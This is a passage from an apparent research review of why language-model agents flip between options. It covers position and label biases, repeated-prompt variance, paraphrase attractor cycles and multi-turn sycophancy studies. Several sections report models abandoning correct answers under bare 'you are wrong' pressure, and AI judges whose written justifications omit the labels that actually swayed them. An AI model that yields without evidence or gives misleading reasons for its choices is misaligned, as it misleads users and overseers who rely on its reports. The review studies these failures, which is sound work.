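| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | 33% |
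| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | 22% |

Keeping the options in a fixed order would prevent nearly all of GPT-4o's switching. It would help much less with o1-mini, which changed its answer almost as often when a question was repeated in the same order as when the options were swapped. These are rough estimates for older models, and only a sample of the questions in the order-swap test was repeated.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) combines repetition with reordering on newer models. It put each question to each model 33 times, 21 in one order and 12 in the other. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same, so neither chance nor order visibly affected most decisions.

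The strength of a position bias may also change between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between texts written by people and texts written by other models. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% and 49% of the time.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used far more repetitions per question, asking two models to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one. Because the study randomized the order from one trial to the next, some of that variation may come from position bias, which it cannot separate from randomness in the models' choices. At temperature 0, the share of differing verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

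*Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) treats position bias and inconsistent answers to a repeated prompt as separate problems. For an agent that chooses repeatedly, the two problems need different remedies. Fixing the order of the options removes switches caused by shuffling, but only pooling several answers or storing the decision reduces switches caused by chance.

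### Asking in both orders

A common remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and combine the results. If the tester combines only the final answers, any pair where the answer changes with the order becomes a tie. This keeps position from creating a false winner, but it also hides real preferences. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own product descriptions in 83% of the cases where order did not decide the outcome. But order decided 72% of the comparisons, and the model's preference across all of them appeared to be only 63%.

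A tie does little harm in a ranking of many options, and Yazan gives each tied option half a win. But the library agent has to break the tie, and a fresh random draw at every step would keep it switching between the two options.

Combining scores preserves more information than combining answers. Suppose A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0, and the first slot adds 0.5. With A first, the scores are 0.8 for A and 0 for B. With B first, they are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The answers conflict, but each option has received the bonus once, so it cancels out when the scores are added. A's total is 1.1 and B's is 0.5, so A wins.

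Doing this with a language model requires the probability of each answer, which companies do not always supply. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) note in *JEV versus LLMs* that Anthropic does not report these probabilities at all, and that OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 Luna when the model reasons before answering. Yin and colleagues' method, which asks the model many times at a higher temperature, can estimate them instead. The agent would have to pool those answers before acting, because acting on each one separately would add random switches.

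Removing order effects completely would not guarantee a good choice. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, then chose the option with the highest product. On questions with at least three options, this eliminated about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions a model got wrong in every order they compared rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of the newly stable errors, the model settled on a wrong option that had already been its most frequent choice.

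Asking in both orders also does not cancel a bias that comes from the labels. If the prompt calls B the proposed option, B keeps that label whether it comes first or second, so it gets any bonus for the proposed option both times.

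## Tests that relabel an option as current, new or recommended

Reordering the options doesn't change a label's effect, so a tester has to measure that effect by swapping the labels and keeping everything else the same.

### Why a label swap can predict cycling

An order-swap test measures how often the library agent picks the first item, but not what it does once the project is running on A. A label-swap test covers both situations that alternate in a cycle, one where A is current and one where B is. It therefore gives the probabilities of leaving A and of leaving B, which determine the correlation between successive choices.

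The test works best if the tester varies the order too. Suppose the agent answers many times in each of four versions of the prompt, and picks A this often (the figures are invented):

| Order of the list | A is current, B is proposed | B is current, A is proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 45% | 75% |
| B first | 25% | 55% |

Swapping the labels moves A's share by 30 points, whichever library comes first. Swapping the order moves it by 20 points, whichever library is labelled current. A tester who assigned the labels at random and compared only the two orders would find the agent picking A 60% of the time when A is first and 40% when B is first. An agent that ignored the labels could produce the same two figures.

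How much the agent alternates then depends on how the real prompt arranges the list:

| Order in the real prompt | Leaves A | Leaves B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 55% | 75% | −0.30 |
| Current option first | 55% | 55% | −0.10 |
| Proposed option first | 75% | 75% | −0.50 |
| Random order | 65% | 65% | −0.30 |

This agent favours both the option listed first and the one labelled as proposed. If the current option comes first, the two biases work against each other, and the agent switches only slightly more than half the time. If the proposed option comes first, both biases favour switching. To predict the agent's behaviour, a tester therefore has to copy the real prompt's layout as well as its labels.

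### Models that leaned towards change

In 2024, Malberg and colleagues ran the largest set of tests that includes status quo bias. They gave 20 models from eight developers 30,000 tests, 1,000 for each of 30 biases. The tests concern management decisions, such as whether a drug company should begin a late-stage trial, and GPT-4o filled in the details. Each test has a control version and a treatment version, which differ in the feature meant to trigger the bias. The models could reason freely before choosing an answer from a scale.

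For most tests, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. On a seven-point scale, answers of 4 and 7 give a score 0.43 away from zero, the same distance as GPT-4o's average on the status quo tests.

Most of the 30 biases had positive averages, so the models usually erred in the same direction as people. Only status quo bias and the disposition effect (investors' tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen) had strongly negative averages. Malberg and colleagues interpret both scores as a preference for change. That interpretation is more convincing for status quo bias than for the disposition effect, since selling either a rising or a falling investment is a change.

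The preference for change does not seem to come from a general bias against whatever the model already has. GPT-4o scored 0.06, close to zero, on the endowment effect, which Knetsch demonstrated with mugs and chocolate.

A strongly negative score is a warning sign for an agent that chooses repeatedly, but a tester cannot convert it into the probability that the agent will leave its current option. The score measures how far an answer moves along a scale, and an answer can move a long way without changing which option the model prefers. The average also covers 20 models, so individual models may still favour the status quo.

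Horton, Filippas and Manning, who use language models as simulated subjects for economics, found the opposite tendency. With their prompts, the models preferred the status quo. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) contrasts their experiments with Malberg and colleagues' result and notes that earlier prompts often combine a status quo label with a preselected answer or a hint that someone endorses the option, so it is hard to tell which of these affects the model.

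Telling a model to resist its biases may not help. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models test items from Malberg and colleagues' collection. They grouped status quo bias with three others: anchoring on an irrelevant number, honouring sunk costs, and ignoring how common something is. A prompt meant to reduce these biases instead lowered the share of answers matching the control version by 4.4 percentage points. The pooled figure does not show how the prompt affected status quo bias alone, but it is a reason to test an instruction such as "ignore the labels" before relying on it.

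### Responses dated 1950 and 2025

Two studies of AI judges are closer to the library agent's situation, because the model has to pick one of two options. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They told the judge that one response in each pair dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates and asked again. They made up the dates and kept the responses in the same order.

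| Judge and material | Picks the first response when it is dated 2025 | Picks the first response when it is dated 1950 | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

Position did not change, so it cannot explain the shifts, but it may help explain why Gemini picked the first story about three-quarters of the time whatever its date. Gemini's 4-point shift on stories is a net difference of only four pairs, which could easily be due to the particular pairs sampled.

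Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and several other kinds of label. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are the same in both papers, so they should count as one finding. The table shows, in percentage points, how far three kinds of label shifted each model's choices between stories.

| Judge | 2025 rather than 1950 | Human rather than AI author | Educated rather than uneducated author |
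|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. The judge was given the full text but may have been unable to check every claim. This reason for using the date is much weaker for stories, where Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift occurred.

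The judges also had to justify each choice in writing, and the justifications were a poor guide to what had influenced them. In *The Silent Judge*, neither model ever gave the label as a reason. In the later study, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications for factual answers and Qwen in 57%, but the dates still shifted Gemma's choices by 37 points and Qwen's by 32. An agent's stated reasons for switching libraries may also leave out the label that caused the switch.

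### From a label effect to a forecast

GPT-4o's 30-point shift can serve as a worked example if "2025" stands for "proposed" and "1950" for "current". Suppose two libraries, A and B, are equally good and their positions make no difference. With a 30-point label effect, the agent picks A 65% of the time when A is proposed and 35% when A is current. It therefore switches away from A with a probability of 0.65 and, by symmetry, from B with the same probability. The correlation between successive choices is 1 − 0.65 − 0.65 = −0.30.

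This agent would switch at 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A sequence of ten choices would alternate perfectly about once in 48 tries, compared with once in 512 for the coin. The label effect would cause a lot of needless work, but most histories would look irregular.

However, the calculation assumes that the agent has the same odds for every pair of options. Marioriyad and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature zero, where its answer to a given prompt should rarely vary. If the answers are completely fixed, each of the 100 pairs falls under one of the four rules for a deterministic agent. Let *k* be the number of pairs in which GPT-4o picks whichever response has the older date. The two percentages, 72 and 42, then determine the rest:

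| Rule | Number of pairs | If *k* = 0 | If *k* = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the newer date (switch) | 30 + *k* | 30 | 58 |
| Picks the older date (keep) | *k* | 0 | 28 |
| Always picks the first response | 42 − *k* | 42 | 14 |
| Always picks the second response | 28 − *k* | 28 | 0 |

The number of pairs cannot be negative, so *k* is at most 28. If 100 projects behaved like these pairs, 30 to 58 of them would alternate at every step and the rest would settle on one library. With *k* = 0, about 30% of successive choices across all the projects would differ, compared with 65% if every project had the same odds.

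The same 30-point effect could therefore mean that every project switches fairly often, or that some projects cycle constantly while most never do. Repeating each prompt would distinguish the two. If repeats of the same prompt always give the same answer, the tester can sort the projects by the rule they follow and look for those that follow the switch rule.

### Labels that stay with the option

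The forecast of alternation applies only if the label moves to the other option after each switch, as "current" and "proposed" do. Real dates would not cause alternation because they stay fixed. If library A dates from 2020 and B from 2025, B is still newer after the agent adopts it, so an agent that favours newer software would pick B every time, even if that is a mistake.

The word "new" can stay with one option or move between the two. In "the new library, released in 2025", it stays with the library. But software that builds the prompt may put the heading "new option" above whichever option the project is not using. After the agent switches from A to B, the next prompt would then label A as the new option, even though the project was just using it. A judge's preference for recent dates is a reason to check such headings, although "1950" is a much stronger label than "current".

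### Random labels and informed advice

Jhang separated a status quo label from a preselected answer and a recommendation. The experiment used 32 everyday decisions between two options, involving matters such as software settings, insurance and subscriptions, and switching cost nothing. The model had to estimate the probability that one of the options was better for the person in the story. Besides a neutral version with no label, each decision came in three labelled versions:

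- One option was the status quo, and the prompt stated that this label had been assigned at random.
- A form had one option already filled in, and the prompt stated that this default was also random.
- An independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option.

Jhang attached each label to one option, then to the other, and subtracted the second estimate from the first. A positive result means that the label raised an option's estimated chance of being better. The table gives the average in percentage points when the model answered with a single number, with 95% intervals in brackets where they are wider than zero:

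| Model | Random status quo label | Random default | Informed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | 0.0 | 49.8 (48.3 to 51.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) | 53.0 (50.0 to 55.9) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 0.0 | 65.7 (59.7 to 71.1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0 | 71.9 (62.8 to 80.2) |
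| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 (−7.6 to 5.5) | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.6) | 50.3 (42.1 to 57.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 (−9.7 to 6.6) | −0.5 (−8.9 to 6.6) | 64.9 (51.0 to 77.3) |

None of Jhang's preregistered tests confirmed an effect of the status quo label or the default. For GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings, the default did not change the estimate for any of the 32 decisions. The status quo label shifted GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates by an average of −0.3 points, or a net ten points across all 32 decisions. But advice moved the estimates by 50 to 72 points, so the models were clearly able to respond to the labels.

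Jhang cautions that failing to confirm an effect does not prove it is zero. Only GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Gemini settings had a registered test of the status quo label, and the other estimates of that label's effect are exploratory. Jhang set five points as the smallest effect worth caring about. The intervals for the status quo label and the default fall within that limit for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude and Gemini, but not for gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-8B.

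When the models gave five weighted estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b also showed a hint of status quo bias, favouring the option with the status quo label by 4.0 points and the default by 4.6. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, but Jhang did not adjust them for the large number of comparisons, so they are weak evidence. Advice influenced this model less in the same format, moving its estimates by 27 points instead of 50.

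The experiment also measured models' opinions about somebody else's decision, not their own choices. This matters most for close decisions, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave an average probability of 50.6% in the neutral version. A model that considers two options equally likely to be better must still pick one when it acts, and it would alternate between them if it always broke the tie in favour of the proposed option. Asking the same models to choose would show whether this happens.

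The advice result suggests another way an agent could start alternating. Suppose a reviewing program recommends whichever library the project is not using. With a 50-point effect centred on an even chance, the agent's estimate for A would be 25% when the program recommends B and 75% when it recommends A. If the agent always chooses the library with the higher estimate, it will switch at every step. If the program always recommended A, the agent would settle on A.

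An agent that follows such a reviewer is not necessarily biased, since advice from someone who has studied the project is useful information. The reviewer is at fault for changing its advice without a new reason. If each prompt contains only the latest recommendation, the agent cannot tell that the reviewer keeps contradicting itself.

### When a label seems to matter

Malberg and colleagues found a preference for change, Horton and his coauthors found a preference for the status quo, and Jhang did not confirm a preference either way. One explanation is that a label affects a model when it seems to indicate quality, as a recommendation or a sign of progress does, and has little effect when it is clearly arbitrary.

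Jhang's results support this best, because the same models judged the same decisions under both kinds of label. The random labels had little or no measurable effect, while advice had a large one. The judge studies are also consistent with this. On factual answers, GPT-4o favoured a response by an expert over one from an unknown source by 18 points, but favoured one by an author identified only as human by just 7.

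The results for author age also suggest that the models were responding to signs of credibility rather than to newness itself. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the judges favoured recent responses but older authors. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, favoured stories dated 2025 by 71 points and stories by older authors by 29 points. If the models were generally drawn to anything young or new, they would have favoured younger authors.

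Labels giving the author's gender shifted choices by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction. Ethnicity labels also had small, inconsistent effects. This fits the explanation, since neither label is a sign of quality. But developers also train models to avoid discrimination, so the models may have learned to ignore these labels in particular.

The age of the models could also explain some of the conflict. Malberg and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, while Jhang's models include several from 2026. Newer models may be less sensitive to labels, but none of these studies gave the same test to both generations. The results for the Qwen3 family do little to settle this. Date labels shifted the 235B model's choices by about 30 points, while the status quo label had no clear effect on the 8B model. But the two models differ greatly in size, and the interval for the smaller one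 is wide enough to include an effect of several points.

If the explanation is right, the opposite findings of Malberg and Horton could come from what their prompts imply. A manager asked to decide about a proposal may take the question as a hint that something needs to change, while a description of an established policy may suggest that it has worked so far. This is a guess, which a tester could check by keeping the decisions the same and varying only the reason given for the label (none, a random draw, or a recent review).

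The labels that the library agent sees are rarely random. Somebody chose the current library, and somebody probably thought the proposed replacement was worth considering. Jhang's small effects therefore do not guarantee that "current" and "proposed" are harmless in a real project. They do suggest an easy precaution, which is to state in the prompt how each library got its label, especially if a program generated the proposal.

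In all of these studies, the researchers decided in advance which option would carry which label and sent each prompt as a separate question, so the model's choice never determined the next label. Marioriyad and colleagues note that interactive tests with several steps could reveal further effects. The correlation of −0.30 is therefore a prediction that none of these studies has tested. A tester could check it by labeling the chosen option "current" and the other "proposed" after every answer, asking again, and comparing the switch rate with the prediction. The result could differ if the prompt also shows the model its earlier answers, since models sometimes defend a previous answer and sometimes give it up when challenged.

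## Experiments in which a model sees its own earlier answers

Steady alternation normally requires the prompt to change after every choice, as it can when it includes the model's earlier answers. Researchers have used such prompts to measure bias or to test how firmly a model holds an answer, but few were looking for cycles. In these experiments, seeing its earlier answers sometimes stopped a model from switching and sometimes made it switch more.

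### Thirty answers in one conversation

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models the same question thirty times in each of two conditions. In one, each repetition began a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers. In the other, all thirty came in a single conversation, with every earlier answer in view. The researchers kept the wording the same but shuffled the options each time in both conditions, so a position bias alone cannot explain a difference between them. They repeated the comparison ten times for each question. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, and Cohere's Command R and Command R+.

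The 36 questions covered nine topics, with four questions on each. On the topic of digits, for example, the model had to name the digit it preferred, generate a random digit, name the only even prime number, and give the fiftieth decimal digit of pi. When GPT-4o was asked for a random digit in separate conversations, it answered 7 about 70% of the time. When it could see its earlier answers, it gave each digit about 10% of the time. Raising the temperature had much less effect. At a temperature of 1.5, the model still answered 7 in roughly 40% of separate conversations.

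The table shows how often GPT-4o gave its favourite answer, meaning the one it gave most often in separate conversations.

| Request | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 77% | 29% |
| State a preference | 89% | 68% |
| Answer a hard question | 68% | 39% |

On easy questions the share hardly changed, because the model was almost always right in both conditions. Most of the random questions had four options, so 29% is close to an even split.

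In one pair of questions, Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between Trump and Biden. When told to pick one at random, it favoured Biden in separate conversations but chose each about equally often when it could see its earlier answers. When asked how it would vote, it chose Biden almost every time in both conditions. Seeing its earlier answers therefore removed the bias when GPT-4o was supposed to choose randomly, but not when it was asked for a preference.

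### Even shares without an order

Vo and colleagues report how often each answer appeared but not the order, so an equal split between two names over thirty turns could involve anywhere from one to 29 switches. The spread between repeated runs would help narrow this down, because thirty tosses of a fair coin typically give a share of heads about nine percentage points from 50%, while strict alternation always gives exactly 50%.

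Vo and colleagues' explanation is that a model that sees a run of 7s in its earlier answers picks a different digit next. A model that always avoided its last answer would alternate perfectly when asked to choose randomly between two names. Each name would get half the answers, as it should, but the order would be predictable, unlike that of coin flips.

For preferences, the share of turns in which each answer appeared limits how often the model can have switched. GPT-4o gave its favourite answer in 68% of turns, so it gave other answers in about ten of the thirty. Every switch goes into or out of one of those ten turns, so at most about 19 of the 29 steps, or two-thirds, can have been switches. The actual number may be far lower.

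Vo and colleagues ran another test that is closer to the library agent's situation. They used questions from BBQ, a collection that probes social stereotypes, in which the text does not say which of two people fits a description. They removed the "unknown" option, so the model had to pick one person without evidence, and the questions did not ask for randomness. Averaged over four models, the favourite's share fell from 94% in separate conversations to 77% in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Successive answers would have differed at most 11% of the time in separate conversations, and at most just under half the time in one conversation. Seeing their earlier answers made these models more varied, but they cannot usually have alternated strictly.

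### A visible answer that stays in place

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's final answers when it can and cannot see its first answer. A model had to say, for example, whether a town's latitude was 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then repeated the exchange, with the original answer either shown or replaced by "xx", and asked for a final answer.

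The second prompt also included advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could combine any advice with any answer. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions. The table shows how often each model's final answer differed from its first.

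| Model | Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | All three kinds | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Opposing | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | None | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | Opposing | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | All three kinds | 42.6% | 18.1% |
| o1-preview | Opposing | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer and the adviser did not disagree, it never changed that answer, even at a temperature of 1, where answers vary considerably. GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers when they were hidden and almost none when they were visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency to keep a visible answer a choice-supportive bias. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt contained no new evidence.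 In the two-state model, showing the answer turns an agent that often switches by chance into one that nearly follows the keep rule.

Gemma might simply have been copying the answer it saw. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some prompts they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of these cases, compared with 8.8% when the prompt displayed its real, correct answer, so it was still using the question. But it also kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although some of that may be due to the advice.

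In another control, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then gave a different answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias disappeared. The library agent may therefore be more likely to stay with B if its log reads "you chose B" than if it reads "the previous agent chose B".

In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, the model read an argument for a wrong option. Telling the models that they had written the argument themselves made all seven more likely to change their answers, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

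### Newer models and recorded reasons

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* finds the same holding effect in models from 2025 and 2026, using short moral stories that the model had to judge "wrong" or "acceptable". In the control version, the prompt showed an earlier verdict and repeated the question without objecting to that verdict. In every model, the verdict changed less often than it would have if the model had ignored the earlier one.

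In the same study, Huang and Zhang also planted verdicts that a model had given only occasionally. If a model calls a story acceptable in 20% of fresh answers, it should switch away from a planted "acceptable" 80% of the time, assuming the planted verdict has no influence. Models switched only about 53% as often as expected when the planted verdict was bare, and 37% to 40% as often when it came with reasons. In this example, the model would switch about 42% of the time from the bare verdict and about 30% from the one with reasons. An agent's notes may therefore stabilize its choice more if they record why it chose B, even when the reasons are poor.

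### Too much weight on disagreement

Models changed their answers less often when they could see them, but they also gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in Gemma's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) requires. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. When the answer was shown, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after subtracting the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

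Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The model should lower its confidence to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and keep its answer. With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

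Gemma switched far more readily when its answer was hidden:

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched | Confidence below which it should switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

On a question with two answers, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information. Gemma still usually followed such an adviser unless the model was more than 77% sure of its own answer.

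Each conversation ended after the second answer, so the experiment measured whether a model changed its answer once but not whether it would change back. Its rates can still be used to forecast how often the library agent would switch if a reviewer always recommended the library that the project is not using. At Gemma 3 12B's rate, the agent would switch at 39.2% of steps, less often than if it chose by coin toss, and its successive choices would have a correlation of 0.22. At GPT-4o's rate, it would switch at 83.8% of steps, with a correlation of −0.68, and produce long stretches of A, B, A, B.

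The forecast assumes that the agent is as willing to leave A as to leave B, which is unlikely if one option is clearly better. The rates also include cases where the advice came from a supposedly perfect adviser, and the model was right to follow that advice.

### Rewording the current text

The best direct evidence of a cycle comes from paraphrasing, a task with no single right answer. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for fifteen rounds. The model saw only the latest version each time. The text began to alternate between two similar sets of wordings, although even a short sentence has many possible paraphrases.

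One example is a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round seven, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating the minority". In round eight, the model called it a "protection" against "overpowering the minority", and in round nine it returned almost exactly to its wording from round seven.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical. They compared every version with the one two rounds earlier, averaged the distances and subtracted the average from 1. If *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*, *M* is the number of rounds and *d* is the distance, the score is

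τ = 1 − (1/(*M* − 2)) × Σ *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂), summed from *i* = 3 to *M*.

A text that alternates perfectly between two versions scores 1, but so does a text that never changes, so telling them apart also requires the distances between neighbouring rounds. Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of rounds and found that even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did odd-numbered versions, but the two groups differed.

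The experiments used 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. The scores for English sentences were 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for Llama 3 8B, 0.71 for Mistral 7B and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. At a score of 0.60, alternate versions still differ a good deal, so for some models the return is only approximate. The cycle also appeared in Chinese.

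### Why a request to reword produces a cycle

A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the current text and change its wording. Suppose a model can express a sentence as X, Y or Z, and favors X over Y and Y over Z. If the current text is X, the request rules out X, so the model writes Y. If the current text is Y, X is available again, so the model writes X, and repeated paraphrasing alternates between the two.

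This is the switch rule, but the task imposes it. Without the request, a model that always picked its favourite wording would write X every time. In the threshold model, the request acts like a bonus for every option except the current one, large enough to outweigh any difference in merit. A prompt that tells the library agent to "suggest an alternative to the current library" would have the same effect, and with only two libraries, an agent that followed it would have to alternate.

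This explanation also predicts a three-step cycle when the model has to avoid its last two versions. After X and Y, only Z is left, and after Y and Z, the model can return to X. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing the model both the previous version and the current one and asking for a text that differed from both. The two-step cycle became a three-step cycle.

The same alternation appeared when a model was asked to polish a paragraph (a score of 0.86), clarify it (0.83) or make it more formal (0.65). Translation into another language and back scored 0.87, but there the return is part of the task. The polishing result is more surprising, because a text should need less work after each polish. It is also closer to the library agent's situation, since a request for an improvement implies that the current version is not good enough.

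### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried many ways of disrupting the alternation. They drew one of four prompts at random in each round, and separately rotated among four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). The cycle continued in both cases, so it does not depend on the tendencies of one model. Higher temperatures made successive versions more different but did not end the cycle until the text stopped making sense.

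Other changes weakened the effect. A longer prompt that demanded more variety in grammar and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after every round also lowered the score. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it only from 0.77 to 0.73, while inserting or deleting words reduced it to 0.66 and swapping words around reduced it to 0.62.

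They recommend generating several paraphrases in each round and picking one at random. Always taking the paraphrase to which the model assigned the lowest probability also disrupted the cycle, but it preserved less of the meaning. Random selection works for sentences because there are many acceptable wordings. It would not help an agent that is told to leave its current library and has only one other available. Changing the request to "keep the current library unless the alternative is better" would at least allow the agent to stay.

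### One capitulation or many

A user who keeps replying "You are wrong" can also make a model alternate between two answers, because the objection applies to whichever answer the model gave last. Many tests of sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to users, stop after one objection, so they cannot distinguish a model that would keep its new answer from one that would change its answer after every objection.

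In *Who Flips?*, a single counterargument changed between 17.5% and 97.3% of initially correct answers, depending on the model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* shows that the wording of the objection also matters. A fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38.1 percentage points more than the control, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion moved them by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite opinion.

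Opposing opinions had the most effect on close decisions. They moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points across all 240 stories, but by 91.7 points on the ten where its own fresh answers had been most divided. In the same study, when the visible answer was one the model seldom gave, objections and other kinds of comment usually moved it back towards its favourite answer. For some models, a first objection could therefore push the model off its favourite answer and a second could push it back.

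In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models kept defending an assigned position over five replies. They told each model which position to defend on each of 100 debate topics. After the model's first reply, the user sent the same message four times, beginning "I do not agree with your argument". GPT-4o judged whether each reply still supported the assigned position. The researchers recorded how many replies passed before the model first abandoned the position, and how many times it switched between supporting and not supporting it (at most four).

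| Model | Replies before abandoning the position | Changes of stance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 |

Qwen2.5 7B averaged 2.63 changes of side per debate, too many to come from single capitulations alone. A debate has at most one change without a return and at most four with one, so at least 54% of the model's debates must have included a return. The same calculation gives at least 31% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 14B's average of about 1 could come almost entirely from single capitulations, or from changing sides every time in a quarter of debates and never in the rest. GPT-4o can have returned in at most 4% of its debates, because a return requires two changes.

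*FIGS* (2026), which presents another sycophancy test, points out that the user in these debates never gives a valid reason to change. This makes the debates less useful for judging whether a model responds sensibly to evidence, but well suited to detecting cycling, since no new information can justify returning to an earlier answer. However, the count includes moves between support and neutrality, so some changes are milder than a switch from A to B.

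### Longer series of challenges

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) sorted conversations by how correct answers changed over eight rounds of pressure. It counted a conversation as oscillating if the model switched between right and wrong answers at least three times, and treated single lasting changes separately. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 oscillated disproportionately often. The most robust models kept the right answer throughout in more than 79% of conversations and oscillated in no more than eight.

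DeepSeek-R1 looked very stable in the debates run by Hong and colleagues, changing its stance an average of only 0.08 times. The two studies used different questions and kinds of pressure, so their results do not contradict each other. The results probably differ partly because the debate prompt told the model to maintain its position, while a model answering a factual question may take an objection as a request to reconsider.

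*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns at temperature zero. On a set of mathematical problems, "You are wrong" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.0% to a low of 29.1%. When the question was repeated without a challenge, accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points between turns, so the challenges, rather than repetition, caused most of the decline.

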